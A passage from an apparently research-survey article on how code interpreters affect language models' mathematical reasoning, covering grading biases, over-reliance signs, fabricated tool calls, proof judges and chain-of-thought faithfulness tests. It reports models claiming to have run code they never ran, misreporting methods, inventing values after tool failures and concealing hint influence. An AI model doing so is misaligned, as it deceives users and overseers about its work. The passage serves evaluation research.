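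GPT-5's bias towards its own writing is a limited problem for PyMath, because each comparison is between solutions from the same model, with and without tools. A bias towards arguments that look complete is more serious. A page of algebra with a hidden gap may look more complete than a sentence reporting a script's result, even if neither is a proof, and this would favour the solutions written without tools. On the other hand, GPT-5 might give too much credit to exact output from a program. Human grading of a random sample of the pairs would show which effect is larger.

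The miss rate penalises valid arguments that differ from the reference solution, a weakness Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. Solving all 45 quadratic equations exactly would settle the six-integers problem, but GPT-5 would have to mark the bound n ≤ 6 and the observation about multiples of 3 as missing. An interpreter makes such solutions practical, so the miss rate may rise partly because models with code solve problems differently from the people who wrote the references. The team also checked by hand a small set of solutions that its measures had flagged, and found myopia in just over half.

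### Scoring only correct answers

By leaving wrong answers out of the three measures of writing, the team also changed which problems each measure covers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much this kind of selection can shift a score. Let C be 1 if a trace ends in a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the trace passes some test of its reasoning. The gap between the pass rate among correct answers and the pass rate among all traces is

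```
gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)
```

The covariance Cov(A, C) is the share of traces that are both correct and pass, minus the share that are correct times the share that pass. It is zero if correct and incorrect traces pass equally often. The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds regardless of why correctness and passing are related.

Suppose that 60 of 100 traces end in a correct answer and 48 of these pass. Of the 40 that end in a wrong answer, 20 pass. The pass rate is 48/60, or 80 percent, among the correct traces, but 68 percent overall. The formula gives the same difference of 12 points:

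```
Cov(A, C) = 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072
gap       = 0.072 / 0.60       = 0.12
```

Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic tasks made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value and presented the altered task separately. A model passed if it gave the new correct answer. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, passed on 50.7 percent of 1,000 tasks and on 58.1 percent of those whose original version it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest could be due to chance. The gap exists partly because the tasks a model answers correctly tend to be easier. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations account for about 43 percent of the gap.

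PyMath compares two versions of each model, and each version has its own gap. If the two gaps differ, they distort the comparison in an unknown direction. The interpreter may help a model reach correct answers on hard problems where its argument would have been weak anyway. These solutions then count against the tool version, while the corresponding failures without the tool are left out, which would exaggerate the harm. But if the tool version's wrong answers rest on especially poor arguments, such as searches with no supporting argument, leaving them out would hide some of the harm.

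A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each version's miss rate is an average over its own correct answers, and that o4-mini with the tool solved all 451 problems it had solved without it, plus 193 more. If its writing on the 451 didn't change at all, missing 52.5 percent of the steps on the other 193 would be enough to produce the whole reported rise in its miss rate, from 45.5 to 47.6 percent. A miss rate of 52.5 percent is believable for harder problems.

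The same explanation fails for GPT-5. It solved only 44 more problems with the tool, and it would have to miss more than 100 percent of the steps on them to raise its average miss rate from 38.8 to 43.8 percent. GPT-4.1-mini solved 13 fewer problems with the tool, yet its miss rate still rose by 4.2 points. The evidence that the interpreter changed the writing itself is therefore stronger for these two models than for o4-mini or Claude Opus 4, for which a similar calculation gives a believable figure. Restricting each comparison to problems that both versions solved would remove most of the uncertainty. PyMath has a reference solution for every problem, so the team could also report miss rates for wrong answers.

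### The case that code extends reasoning

Other research treats the interpreter as extending what a model can think about. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) start from the view that reinforcement learning on text alone mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely and can't produce ones the model would never have written. They argue that a tool removes this limit, and offer a proof.

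The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever it gets that input again. If solving a problem requires the oracle's output for some input, a model that can call the oracle gets the string in one step, while a text-only model has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For any probability threshold, a large enough m pushes the text-only model's chance of reaching the solution below it, while the model with the tool can still reach the solution. The model with the tool can also choose never to call the oracle, so it can still reach any solution the text-only model can.

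This shows that such problems exist, but competition mathematics rarely depends on unguessable strings, so the argument about length is more relevant. A Python loop over 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a longer loop takes about the same, while writing out each check in prose takes space in proportion to the number of cases. Lin and Xu limited responses to 16,384 tokens in their experiments, which leaves room for about 1,600 checks at ten tokens each.

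The comparison only covers whether a model could carry out the *same* algorithm in words. Often the model doesn't need to. For example, the bound on six consecutive integers replaces an endless search with three lines of algebra. The length argument therefore shows that code makes more methods available, but not whether a model that can run a loop will still look for the short proof.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. On 512 hard problems from Omni-MATH, the version with Python scored 51.3 percent with one attempt and 82.0 percent with 256, while the text-only version scored 35.9 and 68.4 percent. With 256 attempts, 15.4 percent of the 512 problems were solved only by the Python version, and 1.8 percent only by the text-only version. Reinforcement learning had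 prepared the Python version for this kind of problem, but the paper labels the text-only model in this comparison simply as Qwen3-8B. If that model lacked the extra training, some of the difference is due to training and not to Python.

Lin and Xu found that code helps even on problems that are not easily reduced to computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well standard algorithms could solve each problem. The advantage from code was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points on the most abstract ones with 256 attempts. They attribute this to three uses of code: turning an insight into a computation, exploring and testing guesses, and handing over long calculations.

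Their own example of exploration shows how little these scores say about the written argument. The problem asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, a certain product of two cubic polynomials has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model tries p = q = r = s = 1 by hand and finds the ratio √3. It computes the roots for several other values in Python, then turns to algebra and derives this condition for a root with b = λa:

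```
p·a²·(3 − λ²) + 4q·a + 2r = 0
```

The model writes that every term except the first is positive, so 3 − λ² must be negative and λ must exceed √3. Lin and Xu describe the model as turning here towards "constructing a rigorous algebraic proof". But the second term is positive only if a is, and in the model's first example a is −1/2. In that example the second and third terms are −2 and 2, so they cancel and λ is exactly √3. The exploration may have led the model to its answer, but the proof is invalid, and neither pass@k nor an outcome reward would detect the error.

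The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. One finds that models with code can reach more answers, and the other that their written arguments are often somewhat less complete when they use it. The studies disagree on whether a program counts as part of the reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues take as their standard a derivation that a person could have written without a computer, while Lin and Xu regard a search over a well-chosen set of cases as a new strategy in its own right.

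*MathConstraint* (2026), a benchmark of automatically generated combinatorial problems, gives some support to the second view. Access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 18.5 to 70.5 percent, and the paper describes tools as a substitute for reasoning at the time of answering. When a problem asks for an object that meets a list of constraints, the object is a witness, so the substitution does not weaken the justification.

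Models appear to benefit from running code rather than from thinking in a programming style. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested this on tasks that need more and more steps. After a model had succeeded with code, the experimenters left the program and its output in the history, told the model that it could no longer run anything, and gave it a task one step deeper with up to three revisions. The paper concludes that reflection, revision and a program to imitate help little when the model can't run code.

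Code can become the main record of a model's reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) presents THINC, a model trained to write no prose between its blocks of code. It writes an average of 349 lines of code per problem, compared with 261 for ReTool. A miss rate based on prose would be of little use for such a model. The code may be a more faithful record than a prose explanation written afterwards, because the final answer has to come from the interpreter's output. But the code can still be unfaithful, since a program can print a number the model had settled on before writing it.

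Some evidence also links good use of code to more checking. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared several models that reason with an interpreter, and found that the stronger ones more often verified intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show what any one of them would have done without the tool. But it does suggest that running code doesn't inevitably lead to thin arguments.

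### Evidence from newer models

All seven models in the PyMath experiment are now old, and no one appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The closest study, *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, 11,572 questions about images with and without access to web search and Python. Tools improved accuracy on all six benchmarks, from 57.8 to 60.1 percent overall. But 9.7 percent of the questions went from right to wrong when the model had tools, which means about 12 percent went from wrong to right. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, because two runs without tools would also disagree on some questions.

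When the model had tools, the average length of its reasoning fell from about 4,900 to 3,000 tokens per question. Each turn was 60 to 90 percent shorter, though a model that stops to call a tool will naturally write in shorter pieces. These figures measure length, and the study did not grade the arguments.

Accuracy can rise or fall when a model's reasoning gets shorter. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports mathematics results for three open-weight models with and without tools. With tools, one model used 31 percent fewer tokens and lost 4.1 points of accuracy. Another, trained specifically for coding, used 43 percent fewer and gained 10.5 points. The third barely changed in length and gained 4.0 points.

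Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, report that having tools available lowers models' accuracy on simple problems. They gave grade-school word problems to models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and called a problem simple if a model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. On simple problems, the mean accuracy of six leading models fell from 93.2 to 86.4 percent when tools were available. On the other problems, it rose from 16.4 to 46.0 percent.

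Part of this pattern would appear even if tools had no effect. The researchers sorted the problems by the same scores they used as the baseline, so problems with lucky attempts tended to land in the simple group and problems with unlucky attempts in the other. On a second set of attempts, scores would drop a little in the simple group and rise in the other. GPT-5.2 fell by 4.3 points on simple problems, although it made only one tool call for every ten of them. Tool calls could explain the whole fall only if over 40 percent of them had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Sorting the problems on one set of attempts and measuring the baseline on another would avoid this bias.

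Evidence about the quality of complete proofs is scarcer. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) covers submissions to a mathematical challenge. The 17 submissions without any code had the highest rate of correct written proofs. Among submissions with code, those that included symbolic checks of the algebra did best, with 52 percent of their written proofs correct. Some submissions included formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When the Lean proof left statements unproved, 11 percent of submissions had a correct written proof, compared with 49 percent when it had no such gaps. Contributors chose their own formats, so these differences may reflect who used each format and which questions they attempted as much as any effect of code on the writing.

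## Signs of over-reliance in the text, the code and the execution log

Most readers have the solution from only one run, but they can still check its text, code and execution log for signs of over-reliance. Nearly all of these signs also occur in sound solutions, so a sign's value as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs in over-reliant ones.

### Phrases that announce a check

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked for such signs by hand. They began with solutions that models had written with the interpreter and that reached the correct answer. They kept those that lost the comparison with the version written without it, and in which the process reward model found errors. From these they took the ten solutions per model that missed the most reference steps. Two of the authors read them independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and noted phrases that preceded or signalled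 tool-induced myopia. The phrases fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Distinct wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical checking | "one checks numerically", "let's verify numerically" | 17 |
| Verification by code | "let's double-check with code", "use Python to analyze" | 13 |
| Approximation and convergence | "results seem to be converging", "verify this pattern" | 12 |
| Systematic search | "exhaustive check up to x", "use code to check possible values" | 4 |

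The numbers count different wordings, not occurrences, and the team merged near-identical wordings. If 20 solutions contained the words "exhaustive check", they would add only one to the last row, so the 4 doesn't mean that searches were rare.

The list also comes only from solutions in which the annotators had found myopia. Nobody counted the same phrases in sound solutions, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Some would fit a sound solution well. For example, "symbolic computation to verify analytical results" describes checking a result after deriving it. Gemini's proposal to "systematically check" the pairings of six consecutive integers would have been equally appropriate after a proof that n is at most 6.

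The annotators found myopia in 54.3 percent of the solutions they read, or 38 out of 70 if every model supplied ten. This share can't be used to estimate how common myopia is, because the team had picked the solutions most likely to show it. All three automatic measures had marked these solutions as poor, yet nearly half weren't myopic. The audit can't show how many cases the measures miss, since the annotators didn't read solutions that had scored well.

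Myopia was more common in solutions by Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini than in those by the Gemini models. The less capable models often announced that they were using code output in place of a derivation, but GPT-5 tended to do this without saying so. Searching for phrases that announce the substitution is therefore likely to work worst on the strongest models.

### What a phrase is worth

Suppose that 20 of 100 correct solutions over-rely on the interpreter, and that the phrase "let's verify numerically" appears in 12 of those 20 and in 24 of the other 80. A reader who flags every solution containing the phrase would flag 36, and 12 of those (33 percent) would over-rely on the interpreter. That is higher than the 20 percent among all solutions, but two out of three flags would still be wrong.

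In general, let b be the share of solutions that over-rely on the tool, h the share of those that contain the phrase, and f the share of sound solutions that contain it. Then

```
P(over-reliance | phrase) = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)
```

With b fixed at 20 percent, other invented rates give very different results:

| Over-reliant solutions with the phrase | Sound solutions with the phrase | Flagged solutions that over-rely |
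|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% | 8% |

If the phrase appears equally often in both kinds of solution, it doesn't help tell them apart. The last row represents a model whose solutions rarely state that code output replaced a derivation but do mention legitimate checks. For such a model, the phrase would be weak evidence that a solution is sound.

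The result also depends on which solutions the reader searches. At the invented rates of 60 and 30 percent, the phrase would raise the probability of over-reliance from 54 to about 70 percent in a group like the one Fatahi Bayat and colleagues audited. To measure the actual rates, someone would have to label a random sample of each model's solutions, including the sound ones.

### Signs in the code

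Code describes a check more precisely than a phrase like "we check systematically", because a loop has a starting point, an end and a condition. The code features below are worth examining, though each has a legitimate use.

| In the code | Sound if | A gap if |
|---|---|---|
| A search limit such as 1,000 | The text proves that nothing beyond it matters | The text gives no reason for the limit |
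| A loop that stops at the first hit | The problem asks for any example, or for the smallest and the loop covers every candidate in increasing order | The problem asks for all solutions |
| An equality test with a tolerance | It checks a value that the text derives | The equality is the claim itself |
| Random sampling or a numerical optimiser | It suggests where to look | The text calls the best value found the maximum or minimum |
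| A handful of small cases | The text proves the general claim | The general claim rests on the cases |
| A condition that differs from the problem's | The text proves that the two are equivalent | The text treats them as the same without a reason |

A tolerance can turn a false statement into an apparent fact. The equation 3987¹² + 4365¹² = 4472¹² once appeared on a blackboard in *The Simpsons*. Python accepts it or rejects it depending on how the test is written:

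```
>>> abs((3987**12 + 4365**12) ** (1/12) - 4472) < 1e-6
True
>>> 3987**12 + 4365**12 == 4472**12
False
```

The first test takes a twelfth root in floating-point arithmetic and gets about 4472.000000007, which is within one millionth of 4472. The second compares whole numbers exactly. The equation is also easy to refute by hand, because 3 divides 3987 and 4365 but not 4472.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, also classify techniques by their role in the solution. They study shortcuts in general, which they call "solution hacking", in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For example, they consider testing candidate roots legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but not if the model stops at the first compatible answer without ruling out others.

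Their definition also depends on whether a solution exercises the ability that the problem was meant to test, which is separate from whether it justifies the answer. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But the argument is complete, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes with the right product must be the answer. A detector built on this definition would therefore flag some sound tool use.

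Comparing the code with the text can also expose a false account of the method. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, asked models to answer questions about the atmosphere by writing a Python function that computes the result. One problem, about how a plume of pollution spreads, required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its calculation used Briggs's coefficients instead. A reader can see this failure of faithfulness in a single transcript, without any experiment on the model, but only by checking the code, because the prose alone appears to follow the instructions.

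Reading code doesn't always reveal its bugs. *BootLoops*, a 2026 description of a toolkit for exact scientific computation, warns that a faulty program can skip part of a search and still report that the search was exhaustive. It recommends comparing the finished list with a total that only a complete list can match. In the six-integers problem, for example, if a program reports checking only 84 of the 90 possible pairings, it has missed some, whatever solutions it prints. Random sampling offers no comparable guarantee, even when the code is correct.

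### Claims of checks that never ran

The statement "A computer search found no longer path" describes an event, so a reader can check it against the execution log. For example, a complete log would show whether o4-mini ran the backtracking search it mentioned in its lame king solution.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule. A transcript counts as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer asserts a result or action that would have needed a tool. Refusals and statements of intent, such as "I will run this in Python", don't count. The study compares the rule with two judge models on 734 wrong answers without a tool call, but it doesn't yet have human labels to test the rule against. In mathematics, vague wording can also make the rule harder to apply. A missing call shows that "I ran a program for n = 1 to 10" is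 false, but "I checked n = 1 to 10" could still be true because the model may have done those checks in its hidden reasoning.

Fabricated checks drew attention in April 2025, when the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of o3 that Transluce tested had no code tool, but it often claimed to have run Python and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, the model claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

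Later measurements differ widely between models and settings. Ran and colleagues confirmed only ten cases in which a model had completely fabricated running code. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted to climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. They found none in frontier models, but they searched the responses for telltale wording and could have missed fabrications phrased in other ways. They also re-examined an earlier benchmark and found solutions that described code that had apparently never run. The benchmark's graders had recorded these as ordinary calculation errors because they scored only the answers.

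*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 first responses, or about 6 percent, even though it had a tool available, while a Gemma model made none. The tasks followed an artificial schedule, and the paper cautions that its figures are not rates for either model family or for everyday use.

Another kind of fabrication can go undetected when a log records only whether a call took place. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had the model call a tool that returned nothing usable. With a system prompt like those in deployed products, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value the output couldn't support or declined to answer for an invented reason. These transcripts all contain a genuine call, so a reader has to compare the claim with what the tool returned. When the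 model was required to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the share of dishonest responses fell to 0.87 percent. A reader can also check this line against the log.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a log that a model can't forge. The software that runs the tools issues a receipt for every call, with the tool's name, the time, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the input and output. It signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. A second program then compares the model's claims with the receipts. It flags a response that cites a call without a valid receipt, or that reports five results when the receipt records three.

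Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted responses, 1,200 of them with planted errors. It caught 94.2 percent of fabricated calls and 87.6 percent of misreported counts, and flagged 4 percent of the responses without errors. The planted errors were simple alterations, such as a reference to a call that didn't exist, so real fabrications may be harder to catch.

Receipts also don't check the reasoning, as Basu acknowledges. For the nugget problem, a receipt could prove that a loop up to 1,000 printed 43, but a solution that stopped there would also pass the comparison.

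### Automated judges for particular gaps

A language model can do some of this reading, and it seems to do better with a narrow question. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) uses a separate judge for each of four faults in solutions to olympiad-style inequalities. The "toy case" judge flags general conclusions that rest on a few specific numbers. Another flags approximations, such as 1.414 for √2, that the derivation or answer depends on, but allows them as a guide to intuition. The other two check for missing steps and arithmetic errors.

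The team compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. The toy-case judge agreed with the labels 91 percent of the time, and the judges for approximations and missing steps agreed 96 percent of the time. The arithmetic judge, which converts expressions into Python and evaluates them, reached only 71 percent. A single judge that checked for all the faults at once agreed poorly with the labels. Eighty solutions is a small sample, and inequalities suit these judges unusually well because they usually concern infinitely many real numbers, so checking examples can almost never prove them. A judge for number theory or combinatorics would also have to determine whether a list of cases is complete.

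Across 29 models, the judges found missing steps in 85.0 percent of solutions, generalisation from toy cases in 59.7 percent and improper approximation in 26.9 percent. Models also make these mistakes without an interpreter, so a reader needs the code and the log to attribute them to the tool.

Ren and colleagues tested a broader judge, a majority vote of up to three models, on harder material. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions in the three sciences, one expert per solution. The judge flagged 17 percent of the solutions the experts considered clean and missed 39 percent of those they considered hacked. It did better in mathematics, where it missed 24 percent of the hacks. Depending on the model, it flagged between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of correct answers on the main set of problems.

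The team treats these shares as lower bounds because, in the labelled sample, the judge missed 40 hacks and raised 32 false alarms. At the same error rates, though, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30 percent of solutions were hacked. The error rates also can't be the same everywhere. The judge flagged 14.1 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, but a 17 percent false-alarm rate would flag more than that even if none were hacked. The labelled sample was not typical of the whole collection because it deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

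Automatic judges of complete proofs have also improved. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a judge with access to a reference solution agreed with medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad on whether 48 of 50 proofs were acceptable. It failed the other two, which the medallists accepted. The judge was instructed to allow routes that differ from the reference but to fail proofs with missing cases or gaps that the argument depends on. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight judges match frontier models on pass or fail at 1 to 10 percent of the cost. However, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of more than 1,300 university-level proofs, reports that judges can reward a rigorous-looking setup even when the deduction is incomplete.

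Formal checking is unaffected by writing style but can be too strict. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses the Lean proof language to check proofs written in ordinary language. The system rarely missed an incorrect or incomplete proof, but of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

A judge's instructions can lead it to mistake sound tool use for over-reliance. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to look for phrases such as "it is clear that" and "one can verify", and to consider whether a competition would demand more justification. Such a phrase is therefore only a reason to examine the step. The grading guidance in *BrokenMath* (2025) is less suitable for solutions with code. It rightly penalises a general claim based on specific cases, but it also severely penalises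 leaving out long algebra, even if the solution explains the method. A solution could therefore lose marks for sound tool use, such as having the interpreter evaluate a large determinant exactly.

### Reading a solution one conclusion at a time

A reader can check a solution more reliably by starting from its conclusions instead of its phrasing. The reader lists every conclusion the answer needs and marks each one as derived in the text, computed by a program, or asserted without support. For each computed conclusion, the reader considers whether even a perfect run of the program could establish it, then checks the log to see whether the program ran at all.

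One of the problems that Sheng and colleagues adapted from textbooks asks for the largest constant C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

```
√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C
```

The answer is 3√2/2, or about 2.1213. A model with an interpreter might write this solution: "By symmetry, the minimum occurs when a = b = c. If all three equal t, the sum is 3√(t² + (1 − t)²), which is smallest at t = 1/2. A random search over a million triples between 0 and 1 found nothing lower. So C = 3√2/2."

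| Conclusion | Support | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum occurs when a = b = c | Asserted | No, because a symmetric expression can have its minimum at an asymmetric point |
| When a = b = c, the smallest value is 3√2/2 | Derived | Yes, since t² + (1 − t)² = 2(t − 1/2)² + 1/2 |
| No other triple gives a smaller value | Computed | No, because the search tried a million triples and the problem covers all real numbers |

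The derived conclusion proves half of the answer, that C can't be larger than 3√2/2, because the sum equals this value at one point. The other half, that the sum never falls below this value, rests only on the search and the assertion about symmetry.

One inequality would supply it. For any real x and y, x² + y² is at least (x + y)²/2, because the difference is (x − y)²/2. Each square root is therefore at least the sum of its two terms divided by √2. Adding the three gives

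```
(a + 1 − b + b + 1 − c + c + 1 − a) / √2 = 3/√2 = 3√2/2
```

With this line in the text, the solution no longer needs the symmetry claim or the search, though the model could keep the search as a check. The reader would still not know whether the model found the inequality first or recognised 3√2/2 from the search and then looked for a proof.

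## Tests of whether the written reasoning drives the answer

To find out whether the model used the inequality to reach 3√2/2, an experimenter would have to change something, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. The experimenter could add a hint to the question, edit the reasoning or code, or adjust the numbers inside the model. Such tests can show that an answer depended on something, but further evidence is needed to show that the dependence was a fault, because sound tool use also makes the answer depend on the tool.

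### Hints in the question

An early version of the test adds a hint to the question and leaves the reasoning unchanged. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their chains of thought didn't mention the hint.

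In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Among answers influenced by a hint, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only about 28.6 percent of the answer texts. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though answer texts are usually shorter and leave out much of the thinking anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the answer text would miss most of the acknowledgements.

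These results carry over only loosely to a code interpreter, because a program's output usually should affect the answer and a misleading hint shouldn't. Models may also report the two differently. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A search that returns the right number is more like a helpful hint, so a model that admits to following a bad hint may still leave the search out of its solution.

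### How the scoring method changes the result

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 hint-influenced answers in three ways. The first method looks for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second adds a panel of three language models for the cases the patterns miss. The third asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

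| Answers scored | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,276 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Sycophancy hints | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The range of 39.7 to 89.9 percent in *Lie to Me* comes from Claude's verdicts. The second method would have given 37.1 to 98.9 percent.

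The two methods disagreed most on sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with these hints, the second method counted an acknowledgement and Claude didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. The methods agreed on 56.5 percent of the cases, barely more than the 53.7 percent expected by chance. Young attributes the gap to different standards for what counts as an acknowledgement. A chain can mention a professor's opinion while restating the question, without saying that the opinion affected the answer.

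The same distinction between mentioning a source and saying that the answer depended on it matters more with an interpreter, because the transcript shows every call whether or not the model comments on it. A model that writes "A computer search also gives 43" has mentioned the search, while one that writes "I have no proof, and 43 comes from a search" has said what its answer depended on. A score based on mentions would treat the two sentences alike.

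### Truncated and altered reasoning

Hint tests show whether a model reports an influence that the experimenter planted, but not whether it uses the rest of its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, paraphrasing it and inserting mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

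In the tennis-ball example, an experimenter could change "2 × 3 = 6" to "2 × 3 = 7" and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written reasoning would answer 12. If it still answers 11, it either ignored the changed line or corrected it.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure confidence as well as the answer. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and compare the model's preference for the correct answer before and after. Let L be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one. The percentage drop is

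```
drop = 100 × (L_original − L_corrupted) / |L_original|
```

A drop of 100 means the preference has vanished, and a negative drop means the model has become more confident. On grade-school word problems, the average drop exceeded 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B was right 99 percent of the time, but its drop was −52.5, so corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer.

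Ye and colleagues also found that the effect peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, and concluded that later steps contribute little. But on the word problems the peak was at step 5 of 6, so only one step came after it. They used small models from 2024. They also tested only problems that the models had answered correctly, and this selection can shift the scores.

An edit is more informative when the experimenter knows which new answer it implies. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In one task, the model traces a short Python function line by line and then predicts its output. The team changed one variable's value in the trace so that it implied a different output. Before the edit, Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, gave the answer its trace implied in 74 percent of cases.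 After the edit, it gave the answer the edited trace implied in only 17 percent. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, both figures were 26 percent.

Somov and colleagues infer that the stronger models bypass the trace and compute the output directly from the function. This is unfaithful by their definition, but it can be sensible. When the edit replaces a correct value with a false one, the function's output does not change, so a model that overrides the edit gives the right answer.

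The gap mostly disappeared when the model only had to pass the intermediate text to a tool that applied the rule. In this version, the test measures whether the model copies the edited text into the tool call. It doesn't show that the model would have relied on that text in its own reasoning.

Text edits can also give a different result from changes made inside the model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two on chains of two to six look-ups among invented names. They replaced a name in the written chain and, separately, used activation patching. Patching leaves the text unchanged but copies in activations, the numbers a model computes internally, from a run in which the step gave a different name.

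With Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2 percent of cases, and patching did so in 76.9 percent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, since a model may simply reread an altered transcript. But some of the gap may come from the limits of patching, since patching the original fact in the question also succeeded only 83 percent of the time.

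### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues, who describe faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt P through the chain C to the answer A, require three properties of the chain:

```
Sufficiency:   H(A | C) is low
Completeness:  I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
Necessity:     changing C changes A
```

H(A | C) is how uncertain someone remains about the answer after reading the chain. I(P; A | C) is how much more that person would learn about the answer by also reading the prompt. Both quantities describe information and, unlike necessity, do not require an intervention.

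Sufficiency is much weaker than justification. "By the standard formula, the answer is 43" is sufficient because it leaves no doubt about the answer, but it doesn't justify that answer. Completeness fails if a hint changes the answer without changing the chain. However, a completeness test can't catch every hidden hint, because I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C). If a model follows a hint and writes a false derivation that ends in the hinted answer, the chain determines the answer, so the prompt adds no further information about it.

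Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity in two ways, by blocking the answer's access to the prompt or the chain and by calculating how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text. They checked the measures on two models whose chains had acknowledged influential hints, Qwen3-8B at a rate of 89.4 percent and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at 54.3 percent. The blocking-based measure of necessity ranked the two in the wrong order, while the sensitivity-based measures ranked them correctly. With only two models, even an unrelated measure would get the order right half the time. The acknowledgement rates also came from judge models, and Young's results show how much such rates depend on the judge.

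When a model uses an interpreter, the results of sufficiency and necessity tests depend on what counts as the chain, C. A loop that prints 43 may be both sufficient and necessary for the answer if C includes the code and its output, but the prose around the loop may be neither if C is only that prose. Treating the output as a separate part of the path lets researchers test whether the answer depends on the prose, the output or both.

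### Edits to an interpreter trace

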